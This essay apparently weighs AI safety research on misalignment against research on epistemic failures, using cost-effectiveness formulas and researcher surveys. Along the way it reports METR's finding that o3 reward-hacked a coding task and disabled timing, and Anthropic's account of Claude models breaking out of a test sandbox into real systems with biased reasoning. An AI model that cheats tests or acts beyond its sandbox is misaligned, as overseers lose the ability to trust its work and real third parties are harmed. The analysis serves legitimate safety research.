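# How to prioritise AI safety research between misalignment and epistemic failures

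## Which failures of AI systems are being compared?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Another part deals with epistemic failure, in which harm comes from false beliefs or bad reasoning, in an AI system or in the people who rely on it, rather than from wrong aims. Either could in principle lead to a catastrophe, and research on the two competes for the same people, money and computing time. Anyone ranking them needs to know which failures belong to which category, and some real cases are hard to classify.

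### Misalignment and intent alignment

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small, well-documented example of misalignment. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3 wrote code that found and returned this stored answer. The code also disabled the step needed to time the work, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

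Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most of the 20 runs with each wording. METR considered the cheating itself fairly benign because it was easy to spot. It worried more that training which rewards such tricks might also reward more careful deception.

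Newer models still behave this way. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gives an influential definition of alignment: an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano called this intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them is aligned, even though the employer prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also make moral errors, or build an unaligned AI while trying to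 build an aligned one.

Christiano drew the boundary there deliberately, because he thought a broader definition would include problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. The likely difference in techniques is a good reason to treat the two families separately. One can accept the definition without accepting his claim about urgency, which is already a judgement about priorities.

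### Four kinds of epistemic failure

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes from misalignment. Its example of a mistake involves an AI agent that runs a power grid. Nothing is wrong with the agent's aims, but it does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

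This is an ordinary error, the kind human engineers also make. The agent lacked a fact or drew the wrong conclusion from the facts it had. Ordinary errors can do great damage, but people tend to discover them through their consequences. Here, the line burns out, someone investigates, and the next version of the system checks the maintenance records.

Errors on foundational questions in ethics, probability theory and decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) get much less correction of that kind. In ethics, for example, no instrument would register the mistake if people or AI systems handed over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreated digital minds that are. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes both possibilities in its article *AI for AI for Epistemics*.

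Suppose an AI that manages a country's savings stakes all of them on a bet with one chance in a trillion of an astronomically large gain. The AI may have calculated correctly that the bet has the highest expected value of any option, where expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Whether the AI has made a mistake depends on whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are that small, and philosophers disagree about this. Getting such questions right takes philosophical competence, the ability to reason well where neither experiment nor proof can check the answer.

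A system can also be wrong about whether its situation is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models to break into fictional targets inside a simulation that supposedly had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave the models internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One of the models, an unreleased research model, ran experiments to check whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to such false beliefs, but has since changed its mind about how innocent those beliefs were.

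The last kind of epistemic failure is damage to the judgement of people who rely on AI. Forethought describes two ways this could happen. People who let AI tools do their thinking may gradually lose the habit of critical reasoning. And a mediocre tool that wins trust early may keep it even after better tools exist, partly by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Both are forecasts, and Forethought offers no measurements of either.

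It also warns of "epistemic misalignment", its term for powerful tools leading people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This danger belongs to both families of failure, because an AI research assistant trained on users' approval might mislead them either because it has picked up their errors or because it has learned to persuade.

### Keep the aims, correct the beliefs

We can often tell the families apart by imagining that the system had the same aims but true beliefs in place of its false ones, and asking whether it would still have done the harmful act. If so, the aims are at fault; otherwise, the failure was epistemic. The grid agent would have sent the power another way if it had known about the worn line. o3 apparently had no false belief to correct. It had cheated even though its answers to METR were accurate about what the user wanted. When the harm comes through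 people's damaged judgement, we have to imagine correcting their beliefs as well as the system's.

In an invented example, a hospital manager asks an AI agent to shorten the waiting list for hip operations. Within a week the agent has removed 300 patients who still need surgery. It may have relied on an out-of-date file and believed that another hospital had already operated on them, which would be an epistemic failure. Or it may have had the right information and pursued only a shorter list, which would be misalignment. The list looks the same either way, but giving the agent an accurate file would help tell the two apart. An agent that was trying to get patients treated would put the 300 back, while one that was only trying to shorten the list would leave them off or find another pretext for removing them.

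The agent may instead have known that the patients were waiting but wrongly believed that the manager wanted a lower number regardless of the consequences. By Christiano's definition that agent is intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what the manager wanted and misjudged what that was. So the test has to correct the agent's beliefs about what people want as well as its beliefs about the patients.

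The test should correct only a model's beliefs about whether an act is harmful or unwanted, not its beliefs about whether a loophole is open. In one of METR's programming tasks, the models often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to read. Correcting that belief would stop the attempt, which would make the failure look epistemic. METR nonetheless counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the models had learned by cheating in training, though it admitted that the label was debatable.

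### Where the test fails

The test gives unclear results when a system's aims shape its beliefs. Anthropic's incidents are the best real example so far. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

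By then its researchers had run a test close to the belief-correcting one. They rewound the record of the incident to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45%, the same share as before. This suggests that the model's aims caused the failure, rather than its mistaken belief.

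In another version, the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to put it. This result suggests that the model's belief caused the original uploads.

The two findings are consistent if the model's belief depended on its task all along. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the run, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its attempts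 to examine the model's internals gave only weak hints. If the diagnosis is right, the case is both a misalignment failure and an epistemic failure, because correcting the one belief would stop one harmful act but leave in place the tendency that produced the belief.

A second difficulty is that nobody can observe a system's aims directly. Christiano acknowledged that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI at all. Knowing what developers trained a system to do does not establish what it aims for. He pointed out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that this is what motivates them. Observers have to infer the aims from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several combinations of aim and belief. Experimenters can therefore keep the aims fixed only approximately.

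Editing a model's beliefs may also change more than its beliefs. When Anthropic replayed the end of the research model's run, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off every time. The model may have lacked only a firm true belief, but the inserted sentence may also have worked rather like an order. Models are sensitive to where such sentences appear, an effect that neither "belief" nor "aim" describes very well. A reminder to Mythos 5 about which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when three steps of its own activity had followed.

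No one can run the belief-correcting test on foundational questions, because there is no agreed set of correct beliefs to supply. Moral convictions are also hard to classify, because they are arguably both aims and beliefs. Shah and colleagues count it as misalignment when training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good, but the belief-correcting test, taken literally, would classify the same case as epistemic. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything a system did and still classify the failure differently, which may account for some disagreements about how common each kind of failure is.

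### What it means to prioritise

The worst outcomes in either family are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held. The second type is important for epistemic failure because it can happen without a noticeable disaster. For example, a civilisation that handed its future to digital minds without any experiences could go on growing for millions of years. If conscious experience is what gives a future its value, almost all of that value would still be lost.

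Nobody knows whether such an outcome will happen, so people usually compare ways of preventing it by their expected value. By this measure, a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is worth ten times as much as a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting it.

Prioritising means deciding where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go, which may not be to the worst problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and epistemic failure a 4% risk. Suppose also that 1,000 people already work on misalignment, so one more would lower its risk by 0.001 percentage points, while only 20 work on epistemic failure, so one more would lower its risk by 0.003 points. The next researcher would do three times as much good on epistemic failure, although misalignment is the greater danger. If epistemic failure were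 so hard to work on that another researcher would lower its risk by only 0.0005 points, misalignment would be the better choice, even though both risks were the same size as before.

The answer can also depend on whether one is allocating researchers or money. Experiments on large models can use a great deal of money, mostly for computing. Progress on the foundations of probability or ethics depends more on finding people who can make it.

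## How can the value of work on different failures be compared?

People most often estimate marginal value, the good that one more person or dollar would do, with the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to *ITN framework* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 while working on GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the three factors exactly, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later presented his version.

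### The three factors

EA Forum gives the definitions as three ratios:

- Importance is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person or dollar increases resources.

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because the percentages cancel. Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so that each per cent solved is worth 10 units. If 100 people already work on it, one more adds 1% to the effort. If that solves a further 0.1% of the problem, the extra person does 1 unit of good. If 1,000 people already worked on it and tractability were the same, one more would do only a tenth of a unit.

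The same result follows from calculus. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, f(r) the share of it that r units of resources solve, and R the resources already in use. The marginal value of resources is I × f′(R), which equals I × (R × f′(R)) × (1/R). The middle term is tractability and the last is neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem, then tractability stays constant and doubling the workforce halves the value of the next person.

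The framework works well when returns diminish in this way, but less well when they are constant or increasing, as they may be in a tiny field whose first few members have to invent methods that everyone else can then use. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant for those cases, which replaces neglectedness with a factor called leverage. The three factors also leave out deadlines, which matter if a problem needs solving before powerful AI arrives.

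*Evaluation frameworks* (Dickens, 2016) argued that the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework is a useful guide but does not match reality, because people ultimately care only about the true marginal impact of their work. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* points out that very few people who use the framework try to solve its equation. They usually give each factor a rough score instead.

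### Scores for AI safety problems in 2022

In the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) scored a list of research areas this way, giving each factor one to three dots. The list covered only problems that researchers could study through experiments on machine-learning systems. The table shows three areas that mainly address misalignment, followed by three closer to epistemic failure.

| Research area | What it tries to produce | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
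|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | Models that avoid gaining more power than they need | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | Models that output only what they hold to be true | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Transparency | A clear view of how models work inside | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Automated moral philosophy | AI systems that do research in ethics | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine learning for improving epistemics | Better judgement by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
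| Interpretable uncertainty | Statements of confidence that people can understand and trust | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Hendrycks's list put automated moral philosophy under alignment, but its main purpose was to stop humanity from locking in mistaken values, so this report counts it as work on epistemic failure. The list's entry for what researchers were doing about it was "Nothing." It scored a single dot for tractability because the problem is hard. Better judgement among leaders scored lower on importance because it would not by itself solve any fundamental problem in AI safety.

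The dots show only a rank order, not how large a difference each dot represents, so multiplying them would be misleading. For example, honest AI and automated moral philosophy differ only in tractability, where honest AI has one more dot. Work on honest AI is twice as valuable at the margin if a dot stands for a factor of two, but ten times as valuable if it stands for a factor of ten.

Hendrycks also considered whether progress in each area would make AI more capable in general. This is a particular worry for epistemic work, because a system that reasons better about ethics may also reason better about how to build more powerful AI. He therefore wanted research on moral philosophy to use abilities that models already had. He thought people should discourage work on leaders' judgement if it began to improve general capabilities. A full estimate of marginal value would have to subtract any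 harm from making AI more capable.

### Why the two risks cannot simply be added

The framework values each problem on its own, but the value of preventing an epistemic catastrophe depends on whether misalignment has already caused one. If a misaligned AI has killed everyone, it makes no difference that an aligned AI would have gone on to make a terrible philosophical mistake. A simple formula takes account of this:

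V = (1 − p)(1 − q × s)

Here V is the expected value of the future, as a share of what it would be worth if neither catastrophe happened. The chance of a misalignment catastrophe, which the formula assumes would destroy everything of value, is p. The chance of an epistemic catastrophe if there is no misalignment catastrophe is q, and s is the share of value that an epistemic catastrophe would destroy.

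Suppose p and q are both 20% and s is 0.5. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 end in a misalignment catastrophe and are worth nothing. Of the other 80, 16 suffer an epistemic catastrophe and keep half their value. The remaining 64 keep all their value. The total value is 64 plus 8, or 72 out of a possible 100, so V is 0.72.

Halving p would raise V by 0.09, to 0.81, while halving q would raise it by 0.04, to 0.76. Halving the risk of misalignment is therefore worth 2.25 times as much, even though p and q are equal, because an epistemic catastrophe can do damage only in the 80 futures that avoid misalignment, and there it destroys only half the value. On these numbers, epistemic work should come first only if q is at least 2.25 times as easy to halve as p at the margin, or if the work has other benefits, such as making misalignment less likely.

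In general, halving p gains p(1 − qs)/2 and halving q gains (1 − p)qs/2. Halving p gains more whenever p is greater than q × s, which means whenever the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is greater than the share of value we would expect to lose to epistemic failure if misalignment were avoided. The next table keeps q at 20% and varies p and s.

| p | s | V now | V if p halves | V if q halves | Gain from halving p ÷ gain from halving q |
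|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.475 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 12.25 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.8775 | 0.9025 | 0.47 |

If p is 20%, halving p and halving q are worth the same only if an epistemic catastrophe destroys all of the future's value, as it might if the future belonged entirely to digital minds without any experiences. If s is 0.5, they are worth the same when p is 10%, and halving q is worth about twice as much as halving p when p is 5%. Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely, or that a philosophical mistake could destroy nearly all of the future's value, may therefore rank epistemic work first without disagreeing about anything else. Researchers' estimates of these probabilities differ widely.

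The ranking can also depend on how we measure progress. In the bottom row of the table, halving q is better than halving p. But cutting p by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, would raise V by 0.009, while cutting q by one point would raise it by less than 0.005. It makes sense to compare halvings if a year's work removes a fixed share of a risk, and one-point cuts if it removes a fixed number of points. We can't tell from the formula which is true, because that is a question about tractability.

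Progress on either risk makes progress on the other more valuable. Once p has fallen from 20% to 10%, halving q gains 0.045 instead of 0.04, because more futures survive to benefit from good judgement.

The formula also treats p and q as separate, but they may not be. Suppose a company releases a misaligned model because its leaders believed a bad argument that it was safe. The failure is partly epistemic, but the harm comes through misalignment, so the harm counts towards p. Better reasoning among those leaders would lower p, and a comparison based only on halving q would leave out that benefit.

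### How people and money are divided now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to November 2025 and sorts about 700 links to papers, posts and organisations into research agendas. None of the agendas is specifically about how well AI systems reason or do philosophy. The nearest is agent foundations, which tries to make ideas such as agency and decision theory precise, mainly to help align very powerful AI. The agendas list roughly 770 outputs, possibly with some duplicates. Agent foundations has 10 of these, while methods for looking inside models have about 200 and tests of what models can and will do have about 180. Honesty, which Hendrycks considered highly neglected in 2022, now has separate agendas for lie detectors and for tests of deception, with 24 outputs between them.

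The review probably misses some epistemic work because it leaves out policy, strategy and indirect risks, where much of the research on human judgement would fall. Its compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry and acknowledged that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". Wei Dai (2025) argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that problems obscure to policymakers are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, and so neglected. The review also contains some errors. A commenter from one of the groups it covers reported that all three outputs listed for the group had invented titles.

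Staff numbers show a similar pattern. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The active technical organisations it lists have 620 staff, including 8 at the three agent foundations groups. On the non-technical side, Forethought, which works partly on human judgement, has another 8. These 16 people make up about 1.5% of the field.

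These totals are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. One commenter thought the count left out many academics and Chinese institutes. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as safety work. The list gives a total of 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research, however, estimated that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone. This means adjusting a model's behaviour through training, which most large AI companies do as part of making a product. Estimates for individual agendas also span wide ranges. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that 2 to 20 people work on that agenda.

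There is even less detail about funding. A longer version of the review by Arb Research names the funders of some agendas but gives no sums. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment. Outside funders include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One of the few sums on record is from 2022, when Hendrycks mentioned several tens of millions of dollars for transparency research from DARPA, the American defence research agency.

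Only some kinds of epistemic failure are neglected. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models accurate, so ordinary errors get a great deal of attention that counts of safety work leave out. The counts also leave out university philosophers, who have long worked on ethics and the foundations of probability. Far fewer people study how AI systems should reason about such questions, or how relying on AI affects people's judgement.

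Even so, we can put these figures into the framework to see how much the comparison depends on tractability. If agent foundations stands in for epistemic work, the ratio of people working on technical safety as a whole to people working on epistemic failure is 620 to 8, or about 78 to 1. In the first illustration above, misalignment was 2.25 times as important. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next person would do about 34 times as much good working on epistemic failure as on misalignment.

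That number is too crude to act on, but it does show how large a difference in tractability would reverse the result. Misalignment would be the better choice for the next person if epistemic work were more than 34 times harder to make progress on. A difference that large is quite possible. Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 EA Forum essay that, under certain assumptions, most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. The first few people in a new field might also achieve much less than logarithmic returns would predict, until there are enough of them to check one another's work.

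### The case for a portfolio

Diminishing returns are one reason for the field to work on both problems. Each person who joins the problem where they can do more good makes the next person slightly less useful there, until joining the other problem is equally useful. If returns are logarithmic, the field reaches that point when the number of people on each problem is proportional to its importance times its tractability. If misalignment is 2.25 times as important and the two are equally tractable, the best split of 650 people is 450 on misalignment and 200 on epistemic failures. If epistemic work is ten times less tractable, only about 28 of them should do it. Individuals do not need to divide their own time this way, and can work wherever the next person is most useful.

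Variety also helps when several methods are meant to prevent the same failure, because methods that fail independently are less likely to all fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025) studied this for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many safety-critical industries use defence in depth, in which an accident happens only if several layers of protection all fail. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

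To see which case is closer to the truth for AI, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques turned out to share almost all their weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs guide its training;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating by a set of written rules; and
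- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

All three are relatively cheap and fit the way companies already train their models. But they could fail if AI became far more capable than its supervisors, if it improved in a sudden jump, or if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. They also may not work if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

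Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude. Collusion does not affect representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. However, a model that had learned to deceive early enough might be able to trick it. The only condition on the list that threatens both techniques is a model learning to behave well in training but not in new situations.

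Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining the two, and on techniques that fail in different circumstances from the leading ones, even if those techniques are less reliable. For example, if an existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails independently 40% of the time cuts the risk to 4%, while adding one that fails in exactly the same cases leaves it at 10%.

This advice is good only if researchers can tell which techniques fail together. Dung and Mai relied mostly on theoretical argument, called their analysis highly exploratory, and did not measure how strongly any two failures are correlated. Some techniques may also be hard to combine. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas companies now teach models most of their abilities before aligning them.

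Their argument does not carry over directly to the choice between misalignment and epistemic failure. Alignment techniques can back each other up, because one success may be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But a good future needs both an AI with the right aims and good philosophical reasoning, and the right aims do not guarantee good reasoning. In the first illustration, eliminating the risk of misalignment would leave V at only 0.9, and eliminating the epistemic risk would leave it at 0.8.

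Debate and the three feedback-based techniques all rely on a judge, human or AI, that can recognise a good answer. Research that improved this kind of judgement could strengthen four of the seven alignment techniques at once. The comparison of p and q leaves out this benefit.

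## How probable and how severe do researchers think each failure is?

Choosing between halving p and halving q requires real estimates of both. Researchers have published some, but several of those that separate one cause from another date from 2020 to 2023, before AI agents began breaking into real companies during tests. They also cover misalignment in far more detail than epistemic failure.

### A survey of risk scenarios

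Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the views of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 they had contacted in August 2020. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible:

- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
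- Training accidentally teaches many AI systems to seek influence, and they later fail in a way that kills everyone or permanently ends human influence.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. The first three are forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total.

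Individual answers varied widely around these medians. For the first scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and each scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent. Most respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

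None of the five scenarios is purely an epistemic failure, although the third comes close. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* compares the third to a kingdom that falls apart while courtiers keep telling the king everything is fine. The AI systems have the wrong aims, but the damage continues because people believe what the systems tell them.

Clarke and colleagues defined catastrophe to include cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. That definition covers a philosophical mistake, but respondents worried about one could only put it under "other". At least a few of the "other" scenarios respondents described were variations on the misalignment ones, so the 20% is not an estimate of epistemic risk.

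Astral Codex Ten also published some of the survey's unpublished results. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10%, or about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians gives a risk of about 5% from the three misalignment scenarios and 2% from everything under "other". These figures are only a rough guide, because they may not match what any respondent believed.

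One reader used the survey to compare fields of work and calculated that improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. One of the survey's authors doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and work in one field could reduce several risks at once. The reader replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across several problems, and that nobody had better information. Both arguments are reasonable, but the reader's method could not have worked for epistemic failure, because the survey had no separate scenario for it.

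People's jobs may also have influenced their answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. If people tend to rate the problem they work on as more likely, the survey will probably underestimate the likelihood of epistemic failure, because very few people in the field work on it.

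Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces, similarly have no separate entry for epistemic failure. It would have to come under unforeseen risks from human activity (about 1 in 30) or other risks from human activity (about 1 in 50). Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10.

### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano's estimates from 2023 come closer to separating the two families. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, set them out. Christiano thought there was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He divided this as follows:

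| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but they build smarter ones and a takeover follows | 7% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way while technology is changing fast | 15% |

Christiano's examples for the last row were "driving ourselves crazy", making unwise commitments and creating a permanent dystopia. The first two sound like epistemic failures, but a dystopia might be what a dictator wanted. The row was meant to cover epistemic failures, so it is probably an overestimate of them.

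Some of the 7% may belong with the epistemic failures, though. If an aligned AI built an unaligned one by mistake, the takeover that followed would be partly an epistemic failure. Moving the whole 7% would lower the total for misalignment from 22% to 15% and raise the total for epistemic failure from 15% to 22%.

We can use these numbers to compare the value of reducing each risk. Suppose the last row consists entirely of epistemic failures, and every outcome in the table destroys all of the future's value. Halving the 22% risk of takeover would prevent takeover in 11 of every 100 futures, but about 31% of those would go wrong in one of the other ways, so the gain would be 7.6 percentage points. Halving the risk in the last row would gain almost as much, 7.5 points. If only a third of the last row is epistemic, halving that third would gain 2.5 points.

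Christiano did not intend his numbers to support such fine comparisons. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only his 15% estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job. He said he had thought about the other questions "a bit in passing".

### What interviews add

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common account of how a catastrophe might happen. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because not every interview covered every topic.

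One of the two who disagreed, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean, whereas the classic takeover story assumed that AI would misinterpret requests. He thought an AI might still take over, but only because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she thought was around 5% likely.

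Besides misalignment, McLean's interviewees mostly mentioned political and economic dangers such as misuse, extreme inequality and failing institutions. Philosophical error by AI was not among the main themes. This is only weak evidence that few of them thought it likely, because McLean did not ask about it. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has historically been influential in the field.

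### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Even experts who spend weeks discussing AI risk may still disagree about it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group, who were all domain experts. The sceptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate prediction.

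Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after GPT-4 came out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion barely moved either side.

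The participants also estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 from different causes:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI, intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI, unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Human misuse of AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The groups differ by a factor of 600 on the first row, but both think AI is more likely to cause extinction intentionally than unintentionally, by a factor of four in the concerned group and two among the sceptics. Choosing between two risks depends mostly on the ratio between them, so people can disagree enormously about the total danger and still agree about which risk to work on first.

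These causes do not match the two families exactly. Unintentional extinction would presumably include a fatal mistake by a well-meaning AI, but it might also include a misaligned AI destroying humanity as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

Another answer suggests that the concerned group attributed nearly all of the risk to misalignment. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how participants' forecasts would change if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, as judged by a panel the concerned side chose. The median concerned participant said the risk would fall from 25% to 2%. That leaves little risk from epistemic failure, but the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people. A rich civilisation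 that had made a terrible moral mistake would not count.

The researchers tried to explain the gap by looking for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. They paired sceptics with concerned participants and checked whether each answer would bring the two closer. One of the questions best at narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

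The groups mainly disagreed about longer-term questions:

- how soon AI would far surpass humans;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI; and
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The concerned group were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The case for worrying about philosophical mistakes by AI is almost entirely theoretical, so the sceptics would probably find it even less convincing than the case for worrying about misalignment.

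### Failures that nobody estimated

None of these studies included a question about how likely a well-intentioned AI was to make an irreversible mistake in ethics or decision theory. Nor did any include one about an AI causing a catastrophe because it wrongly thought it was in a simulation, or about reliance on AI permanently damaging people's judgement. The only figure that covers ordinary errors is the one for unintentional extinction, which also covers other causes. Christiano's 15% is the nearest to an estimate for the other failures, but it is one person's estimate and combines several failures.

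The choice of questions partly explains this. Clarke and colleagues picked the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, which excluded dangers that few people had written about. "Other" had the highest median, which suggests that many respondents thought important scenarios were missing.

A ranking based only on these surveys would put misalignment first, simply because that is what researchers asked about. It would be a mistake to assume that the missing estimates for epistemic failure are either zero or large. Suppose two people accept Ord's 10% for misalignment, but one expects epistemic failure to reduce the future's value by 15% and the other by 5%. They will disagree about which risk it would be better to halve, and both views are consistent with the surveys.

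### How bad would each outcome be?

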